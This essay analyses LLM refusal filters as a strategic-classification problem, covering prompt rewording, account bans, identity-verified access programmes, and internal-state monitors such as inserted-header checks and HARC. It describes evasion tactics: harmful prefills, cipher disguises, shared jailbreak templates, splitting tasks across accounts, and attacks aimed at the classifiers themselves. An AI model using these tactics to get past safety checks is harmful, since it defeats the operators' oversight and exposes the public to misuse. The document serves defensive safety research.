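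Hardt and colleagues prove that a threshold is the best rule when each set of features has its own cost, as with the books, and a person bears only the difference when moving to a costlier set. For general costs, even finding a near-optimal rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticises the simpler costs as unrealistic, because they imply that between any two sets of features, a change in at least one direction is free. Translating a prompt into another language takes work, for example, and so does translating it back.

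A refusal threshold can work like the book requirement. In another invented example, a program gives each prompt a safety score from 0 to 100, and the model refuses prompts that score below the threshold. An answer is worth 1 to every user. Raising the score by one point takes 0.05 in effort, so a user will add up to 19 points.

| Score before any rewording | Benign prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
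| 90 | 9,300 | 5 |
| 70 | 400 | 10 |
| 60 | 150 | 35 |
| 30 | 50 | 50 |

The operator again gains 1 from answering a benign prompt and loses 20 from answering a harmful one.

| Threshold and users' response | Benign answered | Harmful answered | Operator's payoff | Benign users' total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65, nobody rewords | 9,700 | 15 | 9,400 | 0 |
| 65, users reword | 9,850 | 50 | 8,850 | 37.5 |
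| 80, users reword | 9,700 | 15 | 9,400 | 200 |
| 80, harmful users value an answer at 3 | 9,700 | 100 | 7,700 | 200 |

A threshold of 65 is best if nobody rewords. Once users start rewording, everyone at 60 adds five points and gets an answer. Raising the threshold to 80 stops them, because adding the 20 points they would need takes as much effort as the answer is worth. The operator's payoff recovers completely, but 400 benign users who used to get answers without rewording now have to reword, which lowers each user's payoff by 0.5.

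*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures this side effect. Its "social burden" is the average cost of getting accepted for people who deserve it, whether or not they choose to incur that cost. In the example, raising the threshold from 65 to 80 increases the burden from 0.013 to 0.048 per benign user. Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, an institution facing gaming can't improve on its original threshold without increasing the burden. They recommend weighing accuracy against the burden instead of maximising accuracy alone. In the example, the higher threshold is still better after subtracting what benign users spend, at 9,200 against about 8,813.

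Milli and colleagues show that the burden can also be heavier for disadvantaged groups, and illustrate this with American credit scores. For refusals, the disadvantaged group might be people writing in a second language. If each point cost them 0.12, those who started at 70 would face a cost of 1.2 to reach 80, and they would give up.

The last row of the table lets users value an answer differently, as *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* does in its model. Having to spend an evening disguising a prompt may deter someone who is curious but hardly affect someone planning a crime. If an answer is worth 3 to a harmful user, even the prompts that start at 30 are worth rewording. The threshold then stops no harmful users, and the operator would do better by answering everything, which yields 7,900.

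### A worse answer

Disguising a request can also make the answer less useful to the user. Hardt and colleagues note that a spammer who removes a link to malware may get past a filter, but the message then no longer serves its purpose. They tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using estimates of how much spammers would lose by making such changes. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little.

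Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found that disguises reduced the accuracy of language models' answers by up to 92% in mathematics, though some had little effect. This loss appears to shrink as models improve. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured an average loss of 33.1% for the weakest Claude model they tested and 7.7% for the strongest. They advise developers not to rely on this loss.

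A loss of quality deters disguise less than a fixed penalty of the same size. Lower quality removes only a share of the answer's value, so a user who loses a third still gains the other two-thirds. A disguise that takes no effort therefore remains worthwhile unless the answer becomes useless or the user can find a better one elsewhere.

The loss of accuracy might still make successful disguises less harmful. If harm fell in proportion to accuracy, a 33.1% loss would reduce the harm done by a harmful answer from 20 to about 13.4. The model could then answer prompts with up to a 7% chance of harm, instead of 4.8%. With a 7.7% loss, the limit would be only 5.1%. These estimates are probably optimistic, because a user can ask several times and compare the answers.

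### Repeated attempts and lost accounts

A user who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of getting past a filter that catches 90% of disguises. If the service closes an account at its third alarm, that chance falls to 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. But with five accounts, the user has 15 attempts and a 79% chance. Closing an account therefore sets a harmful user back only by the effort or money needed to open another, which may take no more than a new email address.

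The rule can also hurt benign users, even though they don't search for disguises. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a benign user has a 7.5% chance of at least three alarms in 20 prompts. If the count never reset, 88% of such users would lose their accounts within 100 prompts. Real false alarms would probably be concentrated among people whose work involves dangerous subjects, such as toxicologists and security researchers, so a strict rule could do the most harm to some of the users with the best reasons to ask.

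### Evidence about the person asking

In computer security, OpenAI addresses this problem with a programme that checks users' identities. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that may come from someone who wants to repair the code or to break into a system that runs it. By April, according to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It argued that risk depends on the user as well as the model.

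In OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), one example is a request for code that demonstrates a known software flaw. An ordinary account gets either an automated warning or a reply that opens with "I can't create". An account with trusted access gets the code. The first token now has the distribution P(y₁ | prompt, account), and the limit on its information rises accordingly:

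I(type; y₁) ≤ I(type; prompt, account).

The refusal opening can therefore reveal something about the user that the prompt doesn't contain. The automated warning suggests rephrasing the request if the warning seems wrong, which helps benign users but also invites harmful ones to try again.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three levels of access:

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Some of the requirements |
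|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | individuals and organisations | photo ID for individuals; registration details for organisations |
| Red Team | authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | organisations, up to 75 users | proof of relevant work, background checks |
| Specialized | authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | organisations, up to 25 users | in-depth review in collaboration with the US government |

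Applicants should send links that reviewers can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, presumably because anyone can make one. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a document from recent work.

These requirements plausibly satisfy single crossing. A genuine firm already has the documents and only has to submit them. An impostor would have to set up a company, wait a year and find certified testers, or forge records that a registry would contradict. Nobody seems to have measured these costs. Because approval lasts, they have to exceed the total value of the answers an impostor expects to get. An impostor who expects 100 answers worth 1 each would pay 50 for access. Deterrence therefore also depends on how long an impostor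 can keep access. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and it can withdraw access if it finds any.

Approval doesn't remove every restriction. Anthropic forbids extortion and denial-of-service attacks at every level, and warns that approved users may still get refusals for permitted work. Its cybersecurity approval leaves the safeguards for biology unchanged. OpenAI has separate schemes for biology. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to describe themselves and their plans, and *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access to a specialised model, each with its own safeguards.

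As a rough example of what such a check could achieve, suppose 900 of 1,000 ambiguous security requests come from defenders and 100 from attackers. The chance of harm is 10%, so a model that can't tell the two groups apart should refuse every request, for a payoff of 0. Now suppose 540 of the defenders' requests and two of the attackers' come from verified accounts. The chance of harm among those 542 requests is under 0.4%, so the model should answer them, for a payoff of 540 − 40 = 500. The chance of harm among the other 458 is 21%, so the model should still refuse those.

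### Stolen and borrowed credentials

The two attackers in this calculation might have stolen their accounts. The policy would do no worse than refusing everyone even if 27 of the attackers' requests came from verified accounts, since 27 × 20 = 540. But verified accounts also get help that is more dangerous. If a harmful answer counted as a loss of 200 instead of 20, three such requests would make the policy worse than refusing everyone.

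Both companies have therefore tightened their sign-in rules. From 1 September 2026, OpenAI's individual members must use a hardware-backed passkey or return to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. This kind of passkey is a cryptographic key protected by a physical device, and it proves that the device is present without sending a password that a fake website could record. Members must also turn on the settings described in OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, which aim to prevent account takeovers. Anthropic already requires phishing-resistant sign-in for its two higher levels and will require it for the lowest from 15 December 2026.

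A passkey doesn't stop its owner from misusing the account or lending out the device. An employer or a government might also force the owner to cooperate. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel access among the reasons an organisation might not qualify.

### Legitimate users left out

In the same calculation, 360 of the 900 defenders still get refusals because they haven't verified themselves. Some may not want to give a company their identity documents. Others can't qualify for the access they need. Anthropic doesn't offer the programme on its free plan, and independent researchers can't get past the lowest level, however skilled they are. A new firm may have to wait until it has been registered for a year. This is another form of Milli and colleagues' social burden, and it probably falls most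 heavily on people without an established employer.

Checks are also sometimes wrong. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant reports passing the identity check but not getting access. A support reply says the programme allows no retries or appeals. One complaint can't show how common such errors are, but an error matters more when the applicant can't correct it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

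### Disguises that people share

Copying a disguise takes little effort, even though finding one may take a lot. If finding one takes 50 units of effort and each answer is worth 1, nobody would do the work for a single answer. If 1,000 people share the disguise, the effort comes to 0.05 units each. Zhu and colleagues applied all 28 of their disguises as ready-made templates, so a second user may have little work left to do. One person's passkey is much harder to share among 1,000 strangers, and the attempt would be easier to notice.

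Keeping the filter secret gives limited protection because, as Hardt and colleagues warn, details of a classifier can leak and outsiders can often work out its rule from its decisions. An operator can instead change the filter so that known disguises stop working. If n people use a disguise before that happens, each use costs 50/n on average, so the operator has to block it before the 50th use to keep the average cost above 1. This is difficult because a successful disguise doesn't trigger the filter, so the operator may have to find it by checking the model's answers.

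## Tokens inserted during the answer

STShield checks a reply once, after the model finishes it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that checks a reply repeatedly while the model writes it. At each check, the defence inserts the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn.

These tokens belong to the chat template, the fixed text that a program puts around each message to mark who is speaking. The header, which opens the assistant's turn, often includes a word such as "assistant" or "model". During safety training, refusals came directly after the header, and Zhang and colleagues think this is why inserting it again can trigger a refusal.

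The defence is meant to overcome shallow safety alignment, which lets a model finish a harmful answer once it has started one. When the experimenters began replies with 25 tokens of a harmful answer, refusal rates fell from nearly 100% to below 10%.

### One checkpoint

Suppose a disguised prompt has led a model to write the first 100 tokens of a phishing email. One version of the defence, called rethinking, works as follows:

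1. The program copies the conversation onto a separate branch, reusing the computations the model has already made.
2. It adds the header to the end of the branch, as if a new assistant turn were starting.
3. The model continues the branch for up to 20 tokens.
4. If the continuation contains a refusal, such as "I cannot help with that", the program stops the original reply and sends the refusal. Otherwise it deletes the branch, and the original reply continues from token 101.

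In the other version, the program also adds the header to a branch, but the model writes nothing after it. The program reads the model's internal state at one token of the header. A linear classifier of the same form as the one in refusal-gated decoding turns that state into a probability that the reply is harmful. If the probability is too high, the program stops the reply.

Rethinking can add 20 tokens of computation for every 100 in the reply. The classifier takes about 25 milliseconds per check however long the reply is, whereas a separate guard model took nearly 500 milliseconds to check a 10,000-token reply.

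Neither version leaves the header in the reply. A reply that passes every check has the same wording it would have had without the defence, unlike a D-STT reply, which keeps its forced "I".

### A fixed token and a varying response

The program inserts the same header at every checkpoint, whatever the prompt, so the header is a pooling signal, like D-STT's forced token. The information is in the model's response to it. A doctor who taps a patient's knee learns nothing from the tap, but may learn a lot from the reflex. If x is the prompt, y₁ to y_d are the first d tokens of the reply, and h is the header, the classifier reads the state

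s = f(x, y₁, …, y_d, h).

Because h never changes, any difference in s between two replies must come from the prompt or the reply.

When the operator runs the model, a user can't remove the header or the check. They can still influence s through the prompt, but to get past the classifier, the prompt has to produce a useful reply that also leads to a harmless-looking state.

The data-processing limit still applies to the reply, but it limits how much information exists, not how easily a program can extract it. A disguised prompt may be certain to produce a harmful answer even though the harm is hard to detect from the model's state after it reads the prompt. The harm is easier to detect once the model has written the answer.

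In Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that the internal states for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped immediately after the prompt. As the reply grew, the two groups became easier to separate at inserted headers but harder to separate at the last token the model had written.

### Results on harmful openings and disguised prompts

The classifier's training set contained about 30,000 conversations, two-thirds of them harmless, with a sample of the internal state every 25 tokens. On held-out conversations, it was more than 99.5% accurate for a range of models, compared with 67% for always guessing "harmless".

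In one test, Zhang and colleagues began Gemma-2-9B's replies with 500 tokens of harmful text. They compared their method with several others, including Qi and colleagues' deep alignment, which trains a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals.

| Defence | AdvBench, harmful replies refused or stopped | HEx-PHI, harmful replies refused or stopped | Safe XSTest questions refused or flagged |
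|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.3% | 14.0% |
| Deep alignment | 58.1% | 47.0% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its reply was harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% | 20.6% |
| Granite Guardian, a separate guard model | 99.6% | 95.6% | 8.6% |
| Inserted header, rethinking | 90.8% | 79.2% | 6.2% |
| Inserted header, classifier | 100% | 99.7% | 0.4% |

The classifier also made few mistakes on seven ordinary benchmarks, stopping no answers on four of them and at most 1.8% on the others.

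The 0.4% on XSTest is a single question out of 250. It also seems to count only replies that the classifier flagged. The classifier can stop an answer but can't turn a refusal into an answer, so users would presumably still see Gemma's own refusals (14%).

For disguised prompts, the program ran a check every 25 tokens. The table shows attack success rates averaged over four attacks, each with 50 AdvBench requests. An attack succeeded if no check stopped the reply.

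| Model | No defence | Rethinking | Classifier | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 47.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Ministral-8B | 98.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise these results as success rates below 3%, which is slightly too favourable. The rate for Qwen2.5 was 5%, and on a second set of requests all five models had rates between 3.5% and 8%. Granite Guardian usually let fewer attacks through, but it flagged more safe questions.

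On Ministral, rethinking failed against 60% of the attacks because the model often didn't refuse even after the header. The classifier failed against only 2%, so the model's state at the header usually indicated harm even when the model would not have gone on to refuse.

Anthropic doesn't give outsiders access to Claude's internal states, so the experimenters could test only rethinking on Claude Sonnet 4. They imitated the inserted header by adding an extra assistant message. As the harmful opening grew longer, the refusal rate fell to 15% or less without the extra message but stayed at 90% or above with it.

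### What the classifier may have learned

The harmful training texts came from a GPT model that Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned to answer harmful requests, while the harmless ones came from public collections. The 500-token openings in the test also came from a GPT model fine-tuned this way, so some of the near-perfect scores could reflect that model's writing style. The disguised prompts are a fairer test because the defended models wrote those replies themselves.

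After 1,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on harmless instructions, Gemma's classifier still stopped more than 99% of replies that began with 100 tokens of the prepared text, but the AutoDAN attack's success rate rose from 2% to 44%. The prepared text may have stayed easy to catch because its style was familiar. Some of the replies that got through may also have contained nothing harmful, since the test counts every reply that no check stops as a success.

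A check of this kind doesn't need an inserted token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear classifier that reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal states at the tokens the model writes. This classifier uses every layer of the model and averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token doesn't stop a reply. It sent about 5.5% of real traffic to a second classifier that uses more compute, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic. An inserted header may therefore be a convenient place to read a signal that the answer's own tokens also carry in a less concentrated form.

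### Registering harm without refusing

A model can register harm without refusing because it represents the two separately. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared internal states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token before the reply. They first located the typical states for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless ones that it answered. They then looked at its mistakes:

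| Kind of mistake | State at the end of the instruction resembles | State at the last template token resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request answered | harmful requests | answered requests |
| Harmless request refused | harmless requests | refused requests |

The earlier position thus followed the harmfulness of the request, and the later one followed the model's decision.

Zhao and colleagues then changed the internal states directly. After a harmless instruction, they asked whether it could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the difference between typical harmful and harmless states made the model switch from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the corresponding difference for refusal generally left the answer at "No", which they take as a sign that the model's judgement of harm hadn't changed. This second result is weaker evidence than the switch to "Certainly",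 because a push towards refusing could also make "No" more likely.

Latent Guard is a detector built from the model's state at the end of the instruction. On harmful requests that used persuasion, it was 75% accurate with Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model, was 17.8% accurate.

A larger test supports the separation but not the detector. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compares 15 models on prompts that one model refused and another answered. If each model's score tends to be higher on the prompts it refuses, the score must reflect the model's own decision as well as the prompt. The paper's measure of this effect is 0 for a score that depends only on the prompt. For Latent Guard, it was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 at the last template token.

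They then used harmful requests reworded to look harmless, and harmless ones reworded to look harmful. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused, about 4.5%. The ratios below are approximate because they combine medians over the 15 models.

| Evidence | Harmful prompts caught | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, end of the instruction | 23% | 5 |
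| The model's own refusal | 32% | 7 |
| Latent Guard, last template token | 44% | 10 |

The reading most independent of the model's decision caught fewer harmful prompts than the decision did. The reading at the template token caught more, partly because it detected refusals that a search for standard phrases had missed. In an audit of 135 harmful prompts that the phrase search had counted as answered, only 13 of the replies contained harmful help. Llama Guard 3 also beat the original Latent Guard on all 15 models.

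The header in *Any-Depth Alignment* is made of template tokens, so its classifier may be detecting an inclination to refuse more than a separate judgement of harm. Mishra and colleagues tested only prompts, so their results can't settle this. If the classifier is mainly detecting that inclination, the model in effect decides again at each check whether to refuse. A check could still catch something the model missed in its original decision, because the model can now also use the part of the answer already written.

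### Why the answer can reveal more than the prompt

Softer wording affects the model and the checks on its prompts in the same way. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote each of 647 harmful requests in three versions, from indirect to blunt, with the same aim. Given eight tries at each version, Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt ones and 340 of the indirect ones at least once.

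Karne set several detectors to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. Of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, Llama Guard 3 flagged 4% and gpt-oss-safeguard, the best detector, flagged 55%, so their likelihood ratios were about 4 and 55. Llama Guard 3's ratio is below the 4.95 needed when 1% of prompts are harmful, so its alarms would not be worth acting on if all harmful requests were like these.

Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. For 297 of these requests, it gave at least one answer that two automated graders both rated as harmful. Karne's detectors check only the prompts, so the experiment doesn't measure how many of these answers a check on the reply would have stopped.

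*HARC* tracked the model's internal harm and refusal signals from the prompt into the answer. Prompts that asked the model to play an unrestricted character produced a harm signal but only a weak refusal signal. PAIR's rewritten requests suppressed the harm signal instead. As the model answered both kinds of prompt, the two signals were about as strong as in openly harmful answers. The refusal signal came too late to change the reply, but a check that can stop the reply could make up for that. A third attack, which hid the request in computer code, suppressed both signals in the prompt, and they returned only moderately in the answer.

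HARC is also the name of a training method that ties the two signals together. It measures how closely the model's state points in the harm direction (p_harm) and in the refusal direction (p_ref). For a harmful example, it minimises

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

which is zero only when both values reach the target m. For a harmless example, it penalises any positive value of either. The method applies these penalties both to the prompt and to the first 32 tokens of the answer, and adds ordinary training on written refusals.

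| Model and training | Average attack success, four attacks | Success of the code attack | Safe XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, written refusals only | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, written refusals only | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
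| Qwen2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

HARC stopped more attacks than training on written refusals alone, and it reduced refusals of safe questions. It helped least against the code attack, where the model's state contained little harm signal to strengthen. Applying the penalties only to the prompt or only to the answer reduced attack success by a similar amount, so the experiment doesn't show that the answer's signal is necessary for robustness. Applying them to both mainly reduced unnecessary refusals. The tests didn't include attackers who knew about the method, and further training on about 160 harmful examples could undo its effects.

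### Hiding the answer from the check

A harmful user can try to get the answer in a form that the check doesn't recognise. This tends to make the answer less useful. Benign users have no reason to do it, so the loss of usefulness could help meet the single-crossing condition.

Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the attacks removed about 85% and 51% of the model's advantage over guessing. They warn that attackers could probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

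Hiding can be harder when a check reads the prompt and the answer together. If a prompt tells the model to replace the names of dangerous chemicals with those of foods, the answer may look like a recipe to anyone who hasn't seen the prompt. In tests with people paid to find weaknesses, a system that checked the prompt and the answer separately had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts. One that checked them together had two in 226,000, less than half the rate. With so few failures, the difference may be due to chance. At the first system's rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four failures on average, and two or fewer about one time in five.

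Stronger models lose less accuracy under disguise, partly because they can decode some ciphers that the weakest models can't. Zhu and colleagues used ciphers in 19 of their disguises. Accuracy generally fell more on tasks that needed more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, it fell by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond but by only 12.0% on a biology test that relied mostly on recall. Hiding an answer may therefore do little to deter someone who wants a fact, but more to deter someone who needs help with long reasoning.

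### Where a check on the answer can fail

A filter with less computing power than the model may be unable to read everything the model can. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) studies the limits of filtering under cryptographic assumptions, partly by using time-lock puzzles, which can't be solved in less than a set amount of time. A filter with less time than that couldn't read a message locked in such a puzzle, even if the model could. Reading the model's internal states should narrow this gap, but the code attack on HARC suggests that it doesn't close it. Zhang and colleagues used attacks that produce answers in ordinary language, so their results don't show how well an inserted header works on encoded answers.

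A user can also split a harmful task into parts that are harmless by themselves. If the classifier flags each part as rarely as it flagged safe XSTest questions (0.4% of the time), all the parts of a five-part task would get through about 98% of the time. A check on the whole conversation could detect that the parts form a harmful task, unless the user spreads them over several accounts or models.

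A check on the answer also can't tell a defender from an attacker when both need the same explanation of a software flaw. Telling them apart requires information about the person, such as a verified account.

If the service shows each word immediately, some harmful text can reach the user before the next check. The operator could hold back each stretch of text until it passes, which would add a short delay. Even then, 25 tokens may be too few for the harm to be clear.

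Attackers can also target the classifier instead of disguising the answer. Zhu and colleagues report that one automated attack of this kind got 92% to 100% of harmful biology queries past Anthropic's classifiers, while the strongest model lost only about 2% of its accuracy. Because the answer didn't need a disguise, the attack avoided almost all of the quality loss that was supposed to deter harmful users.
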